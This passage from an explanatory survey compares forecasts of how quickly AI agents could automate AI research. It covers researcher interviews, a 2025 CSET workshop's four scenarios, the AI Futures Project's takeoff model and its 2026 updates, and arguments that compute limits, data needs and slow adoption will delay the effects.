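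They also differed on whether agents would avoid the problems of large organisations. One researcher expected large gains because executives can become bottlenecks for information, and parts of a company sometimes do work of questionable value. Agents could supervise one another more closely, and copies with the same weights might coordinate more easily. But this researcher also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run despite these problems. Someone else expected little gain from better allocation because companies already use their chips efficiently, especially in large experiments.

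Some work needs less compute. One researcher said a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does, so a company with abundant labour could make many more specialised models. Agents could also write high-quality training data for their successors.

Forethought found its five interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers the same year about which tasks make up AI research and when AI might automate them, rather than about what would happen afterwards. Both sets of interviews predate agents that can work for days, so they mainly record what researchers thought before they had much experience of delegating research.

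### The 2025 expert workshop

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop in July 2025 for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One successful researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The participants still disagreed about where this would lead. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four possibilities:

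- **Explosion:** Agents do a growing share of research and raise productivity by 20%, then tenfold, then a hundredfold or more. Faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** Agents do a growing share of research, but each round of improvement produces too little to drive the next.
- **Amdahl's law:** Agents speed up some activities, and the ones they can't do hold back the rest.
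- **Expanding pie:** Research may go very fast, but people keep finding new kinds of work that it needs and that agents can't yet do.

In the growth models, the explosion and the fizzle differ mainly in whether r, the returns to software R&D, is above or below 1. The expanding pie doesn't fit those models well, because they start with a fixed set of tasks.

Participants discussed possible bottlenecks, including computing power, "messy" tasks (which have unclear goals or depend on a lot of context), and real-world data about particular jobs. An AI company has plenty of data about AI research but much less about other industries, so it might fully automate its own research and still struggle to make its models useful elsewhere.

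Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off below human ability in some important areas. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this in advance. For example, models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could treat it as a software problem that developers would soon fix. When agents automate more tasks, the second group expects them to speed up work on the remaining ones, while the first thinks they have only finished the tasks that were easiest to describe and check.

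If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as agents take over the old ones, that would support the expanding-pie view. Direct evidence that agents can do the hardest work, such as setting strategy, could come late, because a company might automate that work only shortly before it automated everything. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long agents take to progress from engineering to running experiments, and then to having ideas. The pace of these earlier steps may give some evidence of when agents will be able to do the hardest work.

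### The AI Futures Project's model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a quantitative model of AI progress in which better coding agents let a company run experiments faster, and better research taste lets it choose more useful experiments and learn more from each.

Suppose a company completes 100 experiments a month and has enough chips for 200. Coding agents could at most double the number of experiments, however many agents the company ran. Agents with better research taste could double its progress again by making each experiment twice as useful. The AI Futures Project's model is less rigid than this example, but further gains in coding still matter less as experiment compute runs short. The project therefore expects any intelligence explosion on fixed hardware to come mainly from better taste.

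The model's first milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can replace everyone else. After that, progress accelerates if agents' taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations, AI far surpasses people within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips. The forecasters based only some of the model's settings on data and chose the rest by intuition.

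The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group.

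Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They consider this speedup much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because other bottlenecks prevent much of a gain in labour from speeding up progress.

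They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of AI's uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

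These results support one another less than they may seem to, because most extend recent trends and several rely on data from Anthropic. If much of the acceleration there was a one-time gain from a new training method, the dates are too early. But most of the simpler methods leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late. The full model's date moves later if the simulations must show a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026.

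Other people who expect rapid progress disagree about how much the METR study should change their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what AI companies were reporting, and questions whether their views should depend so much on the exact points on one graph. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

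Past forecasts give some reason to take early dates seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But people can predict the abilities of new models well and still be wrong about how much those models speed up research.

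### Reasons to expect slower effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly society feels the effects. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't consider such delays permanent and want to study how regulators could make testing faster. Their argument is compatible with a twentyfold speedup in AI research because it concerns what happens after the research is done.

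Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the evidence shows how close AI research is to full automation. They see a growing gap between open-ended work and the tasks in most evaluations, which have results that are easy to check. The index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation. In Kapoor and colleagues' first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

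Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's task horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google. The task horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

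A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If task horizons doubled every four months, agents would reach the same horizon on real work about twenty months after reaching it on the benchmark. Progress would then come later than forecast, but this would not show that it will level off. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and if that continued, the delay would keep growing. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers give agents different work as the agents improve.

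Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they would still call massive. In their forecast, as in the argument about clinical trials, most of the delay occurs outside AI companies.

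People who stress compute limits expect more of the delay to occur inside AI companies. In December 2025, even Lifland gave only a 60% chance that AI would go from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, although he thought that automating chip design and production would help. The slow-corporations essay predicted that growth in computing power would slow by around 2030 as companies reached limits on investment and chip factories. An automated company that needed more chips to continue would then have to wait longer for them.

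The need for real-world data could also slow progress. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed gave the example of robotics, where collecting data takes far longer than thinking about it. The researcher thought the best use of abundant labour might be to build laboratories that give faster physical feedback. Toner and colleagues expect a shorter delay if agents can learn new jobs from little data or practise in simulations.

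### Assumptions behind the gap

Much of the disagreement about fixed chips is about the value of σ. Suppose crowding has an exponent of 0.4 and applies only to the number of workers. AutomatedCorp then has the equivalent of 239 times NormalCorp's labour, before counting its agents' higher quality. With equal weights on labour and compute, it progresses about 2 times as fast as NormalCorp if σ is 0.5, 15 times if σ is 1 and 68 times if σ is 2. Changing σ alone therefore produces a wider range than the one in Forethought's interviews, and nobody has measured σ well.

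Forecasters also make different assumptions about research taste. The AI Futures Project assumes that agents will keep getting better at it until they match the best people. Kapoor and colleagues are less willing to assume that success on tasks with a clear score will carry over to work without one. Forecasters with the shortest timelines also assume that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration and will cause more.

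Some forecasts differ because they are about different things. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2027 and economic growth could still be 5% in the 2030s if most of the world adopted the technology slowly.

People can also see the same evidence and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) suggests this as a reason the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. Suppose two forecasters agree that a result like METR's is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A forecaster who initially gave an explosion a 50% chance should raise that to 75%, while one who gave it 5% should raise that to about 14%.
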